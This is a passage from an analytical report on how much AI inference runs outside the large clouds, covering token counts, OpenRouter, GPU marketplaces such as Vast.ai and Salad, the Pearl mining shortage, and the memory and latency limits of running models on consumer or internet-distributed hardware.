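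Many of the chips in the other 92–97% are used for research, and some had not been installed by the end of 2025. Leading models may also be much larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that its larger size is part of the reason. Demand also varies during the day, so an operator needs more chips than the average load requires.

Potential demand is also much higher than current traffic. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could not meet the upper figure with the longest requests. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year and demand to grow faster, which would probably raise prices for large models. Chips outside a government's reach may therefore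 be physically able to run work that controls block, but already be fully used by paying customers.

### Inference platforms and OpenRouter

The smaller channels differ considerably depending on whether they run models or only pass requests along. Fireworks, an inference platform, runs open-weight models for other companies, mostly versions adapted to a customer's own data. It claims to process 25 trillion tokens a day, according to Activant Capital, an investor. That is about 290 million a second, which is nearly 6% of Exponential View's lower world total and slightly more than OpenAI reported for its APIs. However, the tokens may come from much smaller models than OpenAI's.

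Figures for other platforms are older. In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Tunguz reports that Together AI was processing 2 trillion tokens a day in September 2025. Google was processing 32 trillion a day at about that time. Given how fast the market has grown since, Together AI's figure is useful only as a minimum.

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 60 providers and takes a small fee. In May 2026 it was handling 25 trillion tokens a week (about 41 million a second), five times as many as six months earlier, according to a company announcement reported in Chowdhry's *OpenRouter* (2026). Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) gives a similar rate, but Menlo invested in OpenRouter and presumably got the number from the company.

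OpenRouter handles at most about 3% of global token volume, below the 5–10% that Activant estimates. Its 25 trillion tokens a week come to about 107 trillion a month, only 3% of what Google alone processed at the time. Activant also writes that Fireworks handles roughly nine times as many tokens as OpenRouter, so its estimate would give Fireworks 45–90% of the world's traffic, which Google's count also rules out.

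OpenRouter handled 0.8% of Exponential View's world total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* estimates that OpenRouter had since grown to about 250 trillion tokens a month, which is still 0.8% of the newer world total of 30 quadrillion a month. Dividing the newer OpenRouter figure by the older world total gives 1.9%. OpenRouter's share is therefore about 1%, and almost certainly below 2%.

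The higher figure may come from comparing OpenRouter with API traffic alone. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) noted that OpenRouter processed over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion. Most inference doesn't go through an API that outside developers use, so this comparison overstates OpenRouter's share of the total.

A 1% share can be served with little hardware. At the average output per rack in Epoch AI's estimate, 11 to 31 Blackwell racks, or about 800 to 2,200 chips, could have handled all of OpenRouter's traffic in May if every request had gone to a model like Kimi K2.6. The providers behind OpenRouter certainly use more, because they keep hundreds of models ready and can't keep every rack full. Even ten times as many chips would be a small part of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold. If a restriction pushed as much work as OpenRouter's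 entire traffic to other sites, those sites would need thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

Decentralised networks would have to be large to show up in these totals. About 4.4 trillion tokens a day is 1% of the world's traffic, which is more than the 3.6 trillion a day OpenRouter was processing in May. If a network sells through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's count would already include some of its tokens.

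### What token counts miss

OpenRouter's tokens all appear in some provider's count, so adding them to the world total would count them twice. Inference platforms such as Fireworks serve their own customers but may run the models on a hyperscaler's chips, and Microsoft has built Fireworks' system into its own cloud service for AI models. A platform's 6% share of the world's tokens therefore doesn't mean that 6% of the world's inference runs outside the large clouds. The amount of its traffic that an order to those clouds could stop depends on where it rents chips.

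Model size matters at least as much. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses, and Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. A small model that used 3 billion would need about a tenth of the arithmetic, so a billion tokens of search summaries from a small model may take less hardware than a hundred million tokens from a leading one. A ranking of companies by tokens can therefore differ a lot from a ranking by computing power, and companies rarely publish how their tokens are divided among models.

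Reported token counts leave out private machines entirely, because people who run models on desktop computers or company servers don't report their tokens to anyone. Internet scans can find only the private servers that their owners have left reachable, and they don't show how much inference each server runs.

Usage figures for model-serving software give a rough idea of how much inference is served. Activant reports that the projects behind vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models on GPUs, each claim that their software runs on about 400,000 GPUs. Some of those GPUs belong to clouds and platforms whose tokens are already in the totals. Others belong to companies that run models only for themselves, but the claims don't show how many.

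### Inference by kind of site

The table uses figures for the first half of 2026 and compares them with Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens a second. "Measured" figures are companies' counts of their own tokens, which no outsider has checked.

| Kind of site | Tokens a second, input and output | Share of 5 billion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | 1.2 billion | 24% | Measured |
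| Large clouds serving OpenAI's APIs | 0.25 billion | 5% | Measured |
| Large clouds serving ChatGPT | No figure | Probably large | Unknown |
| Large clouds serving Claude | 0.5–0.9 billion | 10–18% | Inferred |
| Inference platforms, mostly on rented chips | At least 0.3 billion | At least 6% | Inferred |
| GPU marketplaces and decentralised networks | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| Private servers and personal computers | No figure | Outside the total | Unknown |

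OpenRouter has no row because it doesn't run the models. The numbered rows account for about half the total, and ChatGPT and Chinese services probably make up much of the rest.

About 40% of the traffic can be traced to chips owned by the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, mostly through Google's own count. Their share must be higher, because ChatGPT also runs mainly on their hardware. If the untraced traffic were split in line with chip ownership, 78% of it would run on the seven firms' chips, and they would serve nearly 90% of all tokens. Chinese services lower the figure, since Chinese companies run many of them on their own chips. Around 80% is a reasonable central estimate for inference in data centres, but it is inferred from chip ownership and a few companies' token counts. It excludes private machines and doesn't show how much of the other 20% a new customer could rent.

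## How GPU marketplaces and decentralised networks supply inference

Many of the chips outside the largest firms serve only their owners or a few large tenants. GPU marketplaces and decentralised compute networks have much less hardware, some of it in people's homes, but they rent it to new customers by the hour, often one GPU at a time. A customer turned away by the large clouds might well try these services.

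Most of these services own few of the machines they offer. They differ in who sets the price, who picks the machine and who handles the money.

### A rental on Vast.ai

Vast.ai is a marketplace run by one company. A host, the person or firm renting out the machine, installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's software, then publishes an offer. The offer lists a price per GPU per hour, separate prices for storage and data transfer, and a date until which the host promises to keep the machine running. A host with several GPUs can let customers rent some of them separately.

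Once a customer accepts an offer, its terms can't change. Suppose a host lists a machine with four A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, at $2.00 per GPU-hour until the end of March, and a customer takes two of them. The host can relist the other two at $2.50, but the first customer keeps the $2.00 price until then. A sudden rise in demand therefore mainly affects people who haven't rented a machine yet.

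Customers who can tolerate interruptions may bid for a GPU instead of paying the fixed price. The highest bidder's job runs while the others wait, but it stops if somebody rents the GPU at the fixed price.

Vast.ai runs the customer's software in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the host's machine. For inference, the program loads a model's weights and answers requests that arrive over the internet. Customers with variable traffic can have Vast.ai add and release machines automatically, so they don't choose the hosts themselves.

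Customers buy credit in advance, and Vast.ai charges them by the second. They can pay through a card processor or two cryptocurrency services, according to *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Vast.ai pays hosts through services such as PayPal and Wise. According to its guide for hosts, *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?*, customers' prices are typically about 25% above what hosts earn, so hosts get about 80 cents of each dollar customers spend.

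### Salad, Akash and Chutes

Salad runs a pool of idle gaming PCs. The owner installs a Windows application and chooses whether to share the GPU or the processor, how much bandwidth to share and which types of work to accept. A customer gives Salad a container and specifies the type of hardware and the number of copies. Salad finds suitable PCs, runs the copies on them while they are idle, and pays the owners for the time.

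The main drawback is that an owner can take the PC back at any time. Salad replaces the lost machine, but the replacement has to start the container from scratch, and the old machine's local files are gone. Many of the PCs also have home internet connections, which Salad acknowledges are typically slower for uploads than for downloads. Customers deal with this by running many independent copies of the container, which works well for inference.

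Akash uses a blockchain to match customers with providers. A customer publishes an order that describes the machine they need and the most they will pay. Providers bid, the customer accepts a bid, and the winning provider runs the customer's container on its servers. The blockchain records the agreement and releases payment from the customer's deposit as the job runs. On Vast.ai, the host posts a price first.

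Chutes sells model output, so its customers don't rent machines. It runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. GPU owners, called miners, run the models. Validators test the miners' machines and score their work, and the scores determine how much cryptocurrency each miner gets. The supply of GPUs therefore depends partly on the cryptocurrency's price. If the price falls, miners may leave even if demand for inference stays the same.

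Renting out machines and selling model output can overlap. Salad has a service that charges by the token for open-weight models, according to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*, so one pool of PCs can supply both.

In all four designs, each request normally goes to one machine or one group of closely connected machines. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade et al., 2026) distinguishes this from splitting a single model across distant machines, which is a much harder engineering problem.

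### Checking the machine and checking the work

A marketplace can test whether a machine works. On Vast.ai, software checks each machine's reliability, network connection and performance, and a machine that passes can become "verified". A machine that its owner also uses for gaming or mining fails automatically. According to Vast.ai's guide *verification stages*, the algorithm also considers supply and demand and prioritises data-centre GPUs and dense servers, so a gaming PC that works well may remain unverified.

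Vast.ai's guide describes verification as an automated process with no manual review. Data-centre status is a separate label that requires an outside security certificate, so we can't tell from the number of verified machines how many are in data centres. Outsiders can easily confuse the two labels, as CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory*, an independent price tracker, does when it describes verified offers as coming from audited data-centre hosts.

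It is harder to check that a machine did the work a customer paid for. A network can keep signed records of every request, but as Kakkad and colleagues point out, these don't prove that the machine ran the right model correctly. A host could run a smaller, cheaper model and charge for the larger one. Kakkad and colleagues don't think adding a blockchain solves this, even though they work for a blockchain company.

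The promoters of Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in 2026, say that mining it also performs AI inference. Miners multiply large matrices, the main operation in a language model. The network checks that they multiplied the matrices correctly, but not whether the matrices came from a model.

Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, built a miner that used random numbers and no AI model. All 20 of its test proofs passed the network's check. Basu then searched the text strings in the most widely used mining program and found 4,803 related to mining but none related to AI software. The program used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, whereas a model doing comparable work would need 16 to 40.

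A text search can miss disguised code, and a very small model might fit in that much memory. But miners also have a good reason to leave inference out, since Basu estimates it would slow mining by 10–30%. Very few of Pearl's GPUs were probably doing any inference, though a count of GPUs on "AI networks" might include them all.

Networks can try to make cheating unprofitable instead of proving every result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) design a system of random checks on this principle in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. In its simplest form, if a false claim earns a host g and getting caught costs the host L, the chance of a check must exceed g/L. If a host gains $1 a day by exaggerating and could lose a $100 deposit, the network must check it more than once every 100 days on average. This works only if the check reliably detects the false claim and the network can take the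 deposit.

### Who could cut off a customer

All four services spread the ownership of machines among many people, but other parts remain under one party's control.

| Service | Largely under one party's control | Spread among many parties |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Website, search ranking, machine checks, payments | Machines and their prices |
| Salad | Choice of PC, owners' software, payments | Machines |
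| Akash | The website a customer uses to place orders | Machines, bids, record of agreements and payments |
| Chutes | The interface that receives customers' requests | Machines, some of the scoring |

Vast.ai can close a customer's account or remove a host's offers without owning any GPUs. Hosts have to verify their identity with Vast.ai when they sign up, according to its page *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, but customers see little more than a host's ID number and country. When Nanos and colleagues rented a machine in Czechia, they had to guess the provider from the machine's internet address. A government that wanted to find the owner could ask Vast.ai.

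Salad has even more control because it decides which PC does which job. PC owners and customers have no direct relationship, so they would struggle to continue without Salad.

Akash is harder to control from one place because no company has to approve a match between a customer and a provider. A website that gives access to Akash can stop serving a customer, but the customer may be able to reach the network another way. Each provider can still shut down a container on its own servers, so a government could approach providers one by one. That would take longer than sending one order to Vast.ai, especially if many providers have suitable machines.

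Blockchain networks can also become concentrated in practice. One mining pool, a service that combines miners' work and shares out the rewards, had about 21% of Pearl's computing power when Basu measured it. Most miners apparently used the same closed-source program. Kakkad and colleagues write that thousands of separate machines can go offline together if they depend on the same login service or control system.

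### How many machines there are

Vast.ai's homepage, *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure*, advertises more than 20,000 GPUs. CCIR counted 1,762 live offers on 3 May 2026. Both numbers could be right, because CCIR counts offers rather than GPUs, and it tracks 12 types of chip while Vast.ai advertises 68. One offer may include eight GPUs, and one machine may appear in several offers of different sizes. GPUs already rented presumably drop out of the live offers.

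Vast.ai has better statistics, which divide the GPUs of each type into rented and available, and into verified and unverified (*show gpu metrics*). But only hosts can see them (*market metrics*), so outsiders have to work from offers and price histories.

Salad's figures vary even more. Its technical documentation refers to a network of "millions" of privately owned devices. An undated Salad page, *Affordable, Secure, Community Cloud for AI/ML Inference*, gives more than 450,000 earning nodes and more than 11,000 GPUs active each day, about 2.4% of the node count. Most of the difference probably comes from PCs that once earned money but now connect only occasionally or not at all. Salad now claims more than 16,000 daily active GPUs.

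| Measure | Vast.ai | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | More than 20,000 GPUs | "Millions" of devices |
| Verified | Visible only to hosts | No count |
| Online | 1,762 live offers for 12 chip types | More than 16,000 GPUs active daily |
| Rented | About 94% of roughly 2,000 budget machines, late May 2026 | No figure |
| Rough size in H100e | 2,500–20,000, from advertised GPUs | 2,000–6,500, from active GPUs |

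The table covers only part of this supply because it has no column for Akash or Chutes. The figures are the companies' own claims, except for CCIR's count and Basu's figure for the share of budget machines in use.

The conversion to H100e is approximate because neither company publishes its mix of chips. Earnings from Pearl mining give a rough conversion rate, since the mining is mostly 8-bit arithmetic, which is also what H100e measures. In Basu's figures, an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020, earned about an eighth as much per hour as an H100, and the newer RTX 4090 earned about two-fifths as much as an H100. The low estimate for both companies assumes that all their chips are RTX 3090s. The high estimate assumes all H100s for Vast.ai and all RTX 4090s for Salad. The true mixes are presumably in between, although Vast.ai also has some chips faster than an H100 and Salad has some slower than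 an RTX 3090.

At the top of both ranges, the two services together would have 26,500 H100e, far less than neoclouds have. Their total would be about 0.13% of the 20 million H100e that customers had bought worldwide by the end of 2025, and less than 0.5% of the 5.8 million outside the five hyperscalers.

Even the number of GPUs online overstates what a customer can use. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to three causes. Chips lose speed when they communicate over slow links, they lose speed when they overheat, develop faults or share a machine with other work, and hosts sometimes exaggerate what they have. In tests on their own network, measured performance ratings differed from those based on manufacturers' specifications by about 10% for one Nvidia chip and 74% for one AMD chip. Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit of measurement, so they have an interest in showing that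 specifications are unreliable. Still, H100e has the same problem because it relies on rated speed.

A working "distributed" service can be small. The part of their network that they measured had ten servers with eight accelerators each, which they rated as equivalent to about 60 H100s. Customers used about 78% of the available hours, so on average the equivalent of about 13 H100s was free.

### How many are in professional data centres

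Vast.ai says it has GPUs in more than 40 data centres, but doesn't say how many of the 20,000 are there. The machine that Nanos and colleagues rented appeared to belong to a professional provider. CCIR finds two clusters of internet speeds among the offers, and attributes the faster to data centres and the slower to hosts with consumer connections.

Salad's *Priority Pricing* describes the company's machines as ranging from personal computers to those in esports arenas. An arena may have dozens of similar PCs with one owner and one internet connection, even though it isn't a data centre.

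Data on Pearl miners suggest that consumer GPUs are often in large groups. Basu classified 8,012 machines in one mining pool by speed. About 96% were in speed classes typical of consumer GPUs, and nearly 4% were as fast as an H100 or faster. That small group provided roughly 15% of the computing power, estimated from the midpoint of each speed class. Counting machines can therefore make a network look more like a collection of home PCs than it is.

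All 8,012 machines belonged to 15 mining accounts, an average of 534 each. Basu chose the pool's largest accounts, so smaller miners may look different. Hundreds of machines are too many to keep in a home, so some of these accounts probably run warehouses full of GPUs, and others may rent machines from marketplaces or clouds. Hundreds of machines in one place use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than the same number of PCs in separate homes.

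The share of marketplace GPUs housed in professional data centres is uncertain and probably differs a lot between services. It is likely to be high for H100s and newer data-centre chips, because they need server equipment and cost far more than most hobbyists would spend, but it could be low for budget GPUs.

### What a GPU costs

Marketplaces advertise large savings. Salad claims 90% lower costs than hyperscalers, and a customer on Vast.ai's homepage reports saving more than 60%. Neither claim compares the same hardware doing the same job.

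Prices for a single type of chip give a fairer comparison. CCIR sorts other sellers into three tiers. Its Vast.ai page doesn't define them, but the most expensive tier presumably consists of the hyperscalers. The Vast.ai prices in the table come from ten offers that Basu recorded four weeks later.

| Seller | Price of an H100 per hour, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| CCIR's most expensive tier | $6.52 |
| CCIR's middle tier | $3.74 |
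| CCIR's cheapest tier | $2.40 |
| Vast.ai, median offer | $4.18 |
| Vast.ai, cheapest offer | $1.47 |

The median H100 offer on Vast.ai was 36% below CCIR's most expensive tier but above the other two, and the cheapest offer was 77% below the most expensive tier. Large savings are possible, but a typical H100 on a marketplace isn't especially cheap. The price gap between tiers is smaller for newer chips. The most expensive tier charged 2.7 times as much as the cheapest tier for an H100, but only 1.8 times as much for Nvidia's newer B200.

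Gaming GPUs cost much less per hour than H100s because they do less computation. The median offer on Vast.ai was $0.34 an hour for an RTX 3090 and $0.94 for an RTX 4090. At the mining exchange rate, that is about $2.80 and $2.30 per H100e-hour, against $4.18 for an actual H100. The discount is therefore 33–45% per H100e-hour, compared with 80–90% per rental hour. Gaming GPUs also have less memory, which limits the models they can run.

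The hourly price leaves out other costs. Vast.ai hosts charge between $0 and $50 per terabyte for data transferred out of their machines. Interruptions waste work, and somebody has to manage the machines. A host may also be able to read a customer's prompts, since encryption in transit doesn't hide them from the machine that processes them. A hospital or bank might reject a marketplace for that reason alone.

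Kakkad and colleagues show how the cheaper option can depend on volume. Suppose a central site costs F per month plus v per request, and a distributed pool costs f per month plus w per request, with a lower fixed cost (f < F) but a higher cost per request (w > v). The two cost the same at (F − f)/(w − v) requests a month. With the paper's figures of $6,000 and $0.0004 for the central site and $1,500 and $0.0012 for the pool, the pool is cheaper below about 5.6 million requests a month. These figures are invented, so they aren't evidence about real prices, but the pattern fits the advantage large sites get from serving many users together. Customers with small or irregular workloads have the most to gain from a marketplace.

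### How fast the supply tightened in 2026

Pearl also showed how a burst of new demand affects a GPU marketplace. Mining is profitable when the coins a GPU produces are worth more than the GPU costs to rent. The network launched around March 2026, and a developer released mining software to the public on 15 May. The share of RTX 3090s in use on Vast.ai rose from 57% to 77% between the network's launch and the software's release, then passed 95% within days.

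Basu found a similar change across budget GPUs, where use rose from about 57% to 94%. The marketplace had some 2,000 budget machines, so the increase corresponds to about 740 more in use. Basu attributes all of them to mining, but nobody counted them or checked what they were running. For a new customer, the more important change is that the number of free budget machines fell from about 860 to about 120.

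Prices for budget GPUs rose by about 38%, while prices for data-centre GPUs, which fewer miners used, rose by about 15%. Basu treats the 15% as the effect of general demand for AI and attributes the other 23 percentage points to Pearl. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that prices for both groups would have risen by the same percentage without Pearl (the parallel-trends assumption).

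The assumption that prices in the two groups normally move together is plausible but hard to test. The price of an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months, which suggests that Pearl caused a sudden change, but flat prices in one group don't show whether the assumption holds. If a popular new image model had increased demand for gaming GPUs at the same time, the method would have attributed the resulting price rise to Pearl too. The method could also understate Pearl's effect. Some customers who couldn't get a budget GPU may have rented a data-centre GPU instead, and some miners used H100s, so Pearl may have caused part of the 15% rise.

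The size of the price increase is less certain than its direction. Basu gives a 38% rise both for the two weeks after the software's release and for the whole period since the launch. Two comparisons for the RTX 3090 alone give rises of 31% and 90%. The timing is much stronger evidence than any of these percentages, because the RTX 3090's price had been stable for months and then jumped within two weeks of the software's release.

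The burst of demand was also small, at roughly 100 to 300 H100e if each of the 740 machines had one GPU, depending on whether the GPUs were closer to RTX 3090s or RTX 4090s. Machines with several GPUs would raise the total, but it would still be tiny beside the millions of H100e in large clouds. This demand was still enough to nearly fill the budget part of a well-known marketplace.

Owners can supply more hardware when the pay is good. By the end of May, Pearl's network had computing power equal to about 320,000 RTX 3090s, or roughly 40,000 H100e. That is more than Vast.ai and Salad advertise combined, and the network reached that size in about three months. Much of the hardware already existed and was switched from other work. One miner said in a video that he had moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and was earning $220 a day. That is $1.83 per GPU-hour, well above the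 $1.20 median price for renting an RTX 5090 on Vast.ai.

GPU supply that moves this quickly towards a cryptocurrency can move away again. Pearl's price rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell back to $0.61 in nine days in late May. Basu estimates that mining on a rented RTX 3090 roughly broke even at a price of $0.76. In Basu's own eight-hour test, however, machines that cost $5.70 to rent earned about $0.95 at that price. Many miners may therefore have had little reason to stay.

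Unlike a ban, a shortage on a marketplace also leaves customers able to outbid the miners. Even at Pearl's highest price, mining on an RTX 3090 earned only about $0.44 an hour, so a miner had no reason to pay more than that to rent one. A customer who needed three or four budget GPUs could have found them throughout the shortage for a few tens of cents more per hour. Traffic as large as OpenRouter's would need about 2,000 to 5,500 H100e if every request went to a model like Kimi K2.6. That is many times the capacity the miners took, and the budget machines on Vast.ai could not have served that traffic at any price.

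## What can be run on consumer and second-hand hardware

People who own a suitable machine can run models without renting hardware. The specifications that matter most for inference are the amount of fast memory, which determines the largest model the machine can hold, and the speed at which the processor reads that memory, which limits how quickly the model can answer.

### How much memory a model needs

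A model's weights, also known as parameters, take up this much memory:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often release models with two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Rounding each parameter to four bits (half a byte), known as quantisation, shrinks the model to a quarter of its size and usually makes it only a little less accurate. Nvidia's newest gaming cards have hardware for a four-bit format that should be nearly as accurate as 16 bits, according to *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a study of inference on consumer machines.

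A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB of memory at four bits per parameter, so it fits on Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. At 16 bits it would need 60 GB and wouldn't fit. A 70-billion-parameter model is too big for the card even at four bits. Multiplying the number of parameters by four bits gives 35 GB, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) puts the real figure at 38 GB, probably because some parts of the model are stored at more than four bits per parameter.

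A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB of memory for its weights at four bits per parameter. Sixteen RTX 5090s have 512 GB in total, which leaves only 12 GB for everything else. The older RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 have 24 GB each, so holding the weights takes at least 21 cards.

"Everything else" is mainly the KV cache, the model's working memory for a conversation. It grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model from earlier sections, needs about 280 megabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB, so the spare 12 GB on sixteen cards would hold only two. Kimi compresses its cache, and a model that doesn't could need much more.

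### How fast one user gets an answer

Because the processor has to read the weights again for every token, a single user's speed has this limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. The table applies the formula to two models at four bits per parameter, assuming each model uses all its weights for every token.

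| Hardware | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Limit, 30 billion parameters | Limit, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 tokens/s | Doesn't fit |
| Apple computer with an M4 Max chip | Up to 128 GB | 400 GB/s | 27 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s |
| H100 data-centre chip | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 223 tokens/s | 88 tokens/s |

The gaming card reads its memory quickly but has little of it. The Apple machine can hold a model several times larger because its processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory, but it reads that memory at less than a quarter of the card's speed. Eleven tokens a second is still faster than most people read, but at that speed an agent that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts would take half an hour. Real speeds are below these limits, although speculative decoding can produce more than one token per memory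 read.

Many recent models, including Kimi K2.6, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The owner has to buy enough memory to hold the whole model, but the speed depends on how many parameters are used per token. For Kimi, that is 32 billion, or about 16 GB. If sixteen RTX 5090s in one room each held part of the model and read their parts in turn, the limit would be 1,792 GB/s ÷ 16 GB, or 112 tokens a second, almost as fast as the 30-billion-parameter model on one card.

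The data-centre rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips in Epoch AI's estimate has a combined bandwidth of 576,000 GB/s, more than 300 times that of an RTX 5090. It can't give one user tokens 300 times faster, because each step has a delay of about 5 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, which limits each user to about 200 steps a second. The extra bandwidth is mainly useful when hundreds of people share it.

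Sharing a gaming card among several users also raises its total output, though each user gets slower responses. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in tests, one RTX 5090's total output rose from 889 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests to 1,683 with 64, while each user's speed fell from about 56 to 26 tokens a second. Electricity for a million tokens cost about a third of a cent (25 watt-hours) when OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B handled 64 short requests at once, and about 10 cents (864 watt-hours) when Google's Gemma 3 27B answered four requests at a time about long documents.

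*Separating Intelligence from Inference* compares the M4 Max with an H100 that costs twenty times as much, draws forty times the power and is only about eight times as fast. This understates the H100's advantage, because the comparison gives each chip a single user, while a business would normally run an H100 for many users at once. The paper also claims that consumer hardware could handle 70–80% of companies' current inference. The memory calculations show that many models would run on such hardware, but not that companies would find those models good enough or that a desktop could serve a busy office fast enough.

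Software can also be an obstacle. *Silicon Showdown* identifies "ecosystem friction", the work needed to get a model running, as a main barrier on consumer machines. Apple's and Nvidia's inference software can both quantise a model on the user's own computer, but they need very different amounts of computing resources to do it.

### Splitting a model over the internet

Sixteen RTX 5090s in one room could hold a trillion-parameter model. Sixteen people with one card each could also run it from their homes, but answers would take much longer.

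The usual method is pipeline parallelism. A language model consists of layers that process each token one after another. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs the token through them and sends the intermediate result to the next machine. The last machine has to send the finished token back to the first, because the model can't start the next token without it.

Suppose a chain has s machines, each hop between them takes d seconds, the computing for one full pass takes t seconds, and each pass yields k tokens. One user then gets at most

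k / (s·d + t) tokens per second.

With 16 machines, a delay of 30 milliseconds per hop and one token per pass, the hops take 0.48 seconds per token, so the user gets about two tokens a second. This leaves out computing time, but an RTX 5090 reads Kimi's 16 GB in about 9 milliseconds, so even an infinitely fast GPU would improve the speed by only 2%. The same cards in one room could approach 100 tokens a second, because a hop across a local network takes a fraction of a millisecond.

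The easiest way to improve this is to raise k with speculative decoding, which lets the chain check several guessed tokens in one pass. In *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) got between three and four accepted tokens per pass with an 8-billion-parameter model on coding problems. With k at 3.9, the chain of 16 would produce about eight tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with. But they ran their tests on data-centre GPUs with very fast links, using models that would fit on one card, and several of them work for Gradient Network, which develops decentralised inference software. Their results are decent evidence about k but little evidence of how the chain would perform over the internet.

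#### Many requests at once

A single request leaves most of the chain idle, because only one machine can work on it at a time. The operator can use the idle machines for other people's requests. If 16 groups of requests move around the chain together, one group finishes a pass every 30 milliseconds instead of every 480. With ten requests in each group, the chain produces about 330 tokens a second in total. Each user still gets two tokens a second, because each token has to make all 16 hops.

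The extra requests need memory. Caches for 160 conversations of 8,000 tokens would take about 45 GB, far more than the 12 GB left over on sixteen cards, so the operator would need at least 18. They also put more data on each link. The time for a hop is roughly

delay from distance + data sent ÷ link speed,

and the amount of data grows with the number of requests in a group.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model across three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania and ran 32 requests together. Sending the intermediate results between machines took 58 milliseconds per step, compared with 10 milliseconds when all three were in one data centre. This raised the network's share of the total time from 18% to 57%.

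The reported percentages imply that each step took about 102 milliseconds, including 41 milliseconds of computing, so each of the 32 users got around 10 tokens a second and the group got around 310. The computing time is consistent with the memory formula, since the model has 60 GB of weights at 16 bits per parameter and an RTX 5090 needs at least 33 milliseconds to read them.

Most of the 58 milliseconds came from the amount of data rather than the distance. The 32 requests sent 416 kilobytes over each link, and the slower link, at 76.5 megabits a second, took about 44 milliseconds to carry that. A single request would have sent 13 kilobytes. Distance is therefore the main problem for one user, but the upload speed of home connections matters more for a large group. Home connections often run at only 20 to 500 megabits a second, according to Chen and colleagues.

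This also explains why speculative decoding can backfire. Every guessed token adds data to each hop. That barely slows a lone user, but Chen and colleagues found that it could make a busy chain slower overall. Their system, BloomBee, discards unpromising guesses before sending them. It also compresses the data, leaves out machines with slow connections and moves part of the cache into ordinary computer memory so that the chain needs fewer machines. It produced up to 1.76 times as many tokens as earlier systems and cut the average wait by up to 43%. These are the best cases in the team's own tests, and BloomBee is designed for work that isn't urgent, such as processing a large set of documents overnight.

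#### What people have actually run

Petals, a research project from 2022, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on volunteers' GPUs at about one token a second. Delphi Digital (2026), which researches and invests in cryptocurrency projects, describes a much faster demonstration by a project called c0mpute.

| Test | Model size | Machines | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | 176 billion | Volunteers' GPUs | About 1 |
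| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 30 billion | 3 RTX 5090s in 3 US states | About 10, inferred, with 32 users |
| c0mpute, 2026 | 744 billion | 7 RTX PRO 6000s in 6 US states | About 30 |

The c0mpute figure is plausible. Round trips between its machines took 22 to 75 milliseconds, so a one-way hop took roughly 11 to 37. Seven hops would take 0.08 to 0.26 seconds, so producing 30 tokens a second would require two to eight tokens per pass. The middle of that range is a little above what Song and colleagues measured. c0mpute also published the machines' addresses and the delays between them, which makes the claim easier to check.

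This is still one demonstration by a very new project with an anonymous founder and its own cryptocurrency. Delphi Digital wants to see independent tests with many users at once. The hardware was also unusual for a home, since an RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with 96 GB of memory that costs several times as much as an RTX 5090. The same model at four bits would need at least twelve RTX 5090s, and the extra hops would slow it down.

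A chain of strangers' computers stops working when any machine leaves, unless another machine can take over the same layers. If each of 16 machines is available 95% of the time, all 16 are available only 44% of the time. The machines also have to process unencrypted intermediate results, and Delphi Digital cites research that reconstructed users' prompts from such results with over 90% accuracy. This matters much more to a company with confidential data than to somebody who only wants the output.

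### A cluster of used data-centre chips

Putting the cards in one place avoids the internet delays, and buying them second-hand can make this cheap. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built DumpsterCluster, a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s (a data-centre chip from 2018), entirely from used parts and ran it for a year.

The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024, when the researchers paid around $200 for each V100 GPU. By March 2026 the price of a V100 had fallen to about $60, less than 1% of its launch price, and an identical cluster would have cost $22,000. A new system with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $600,000.

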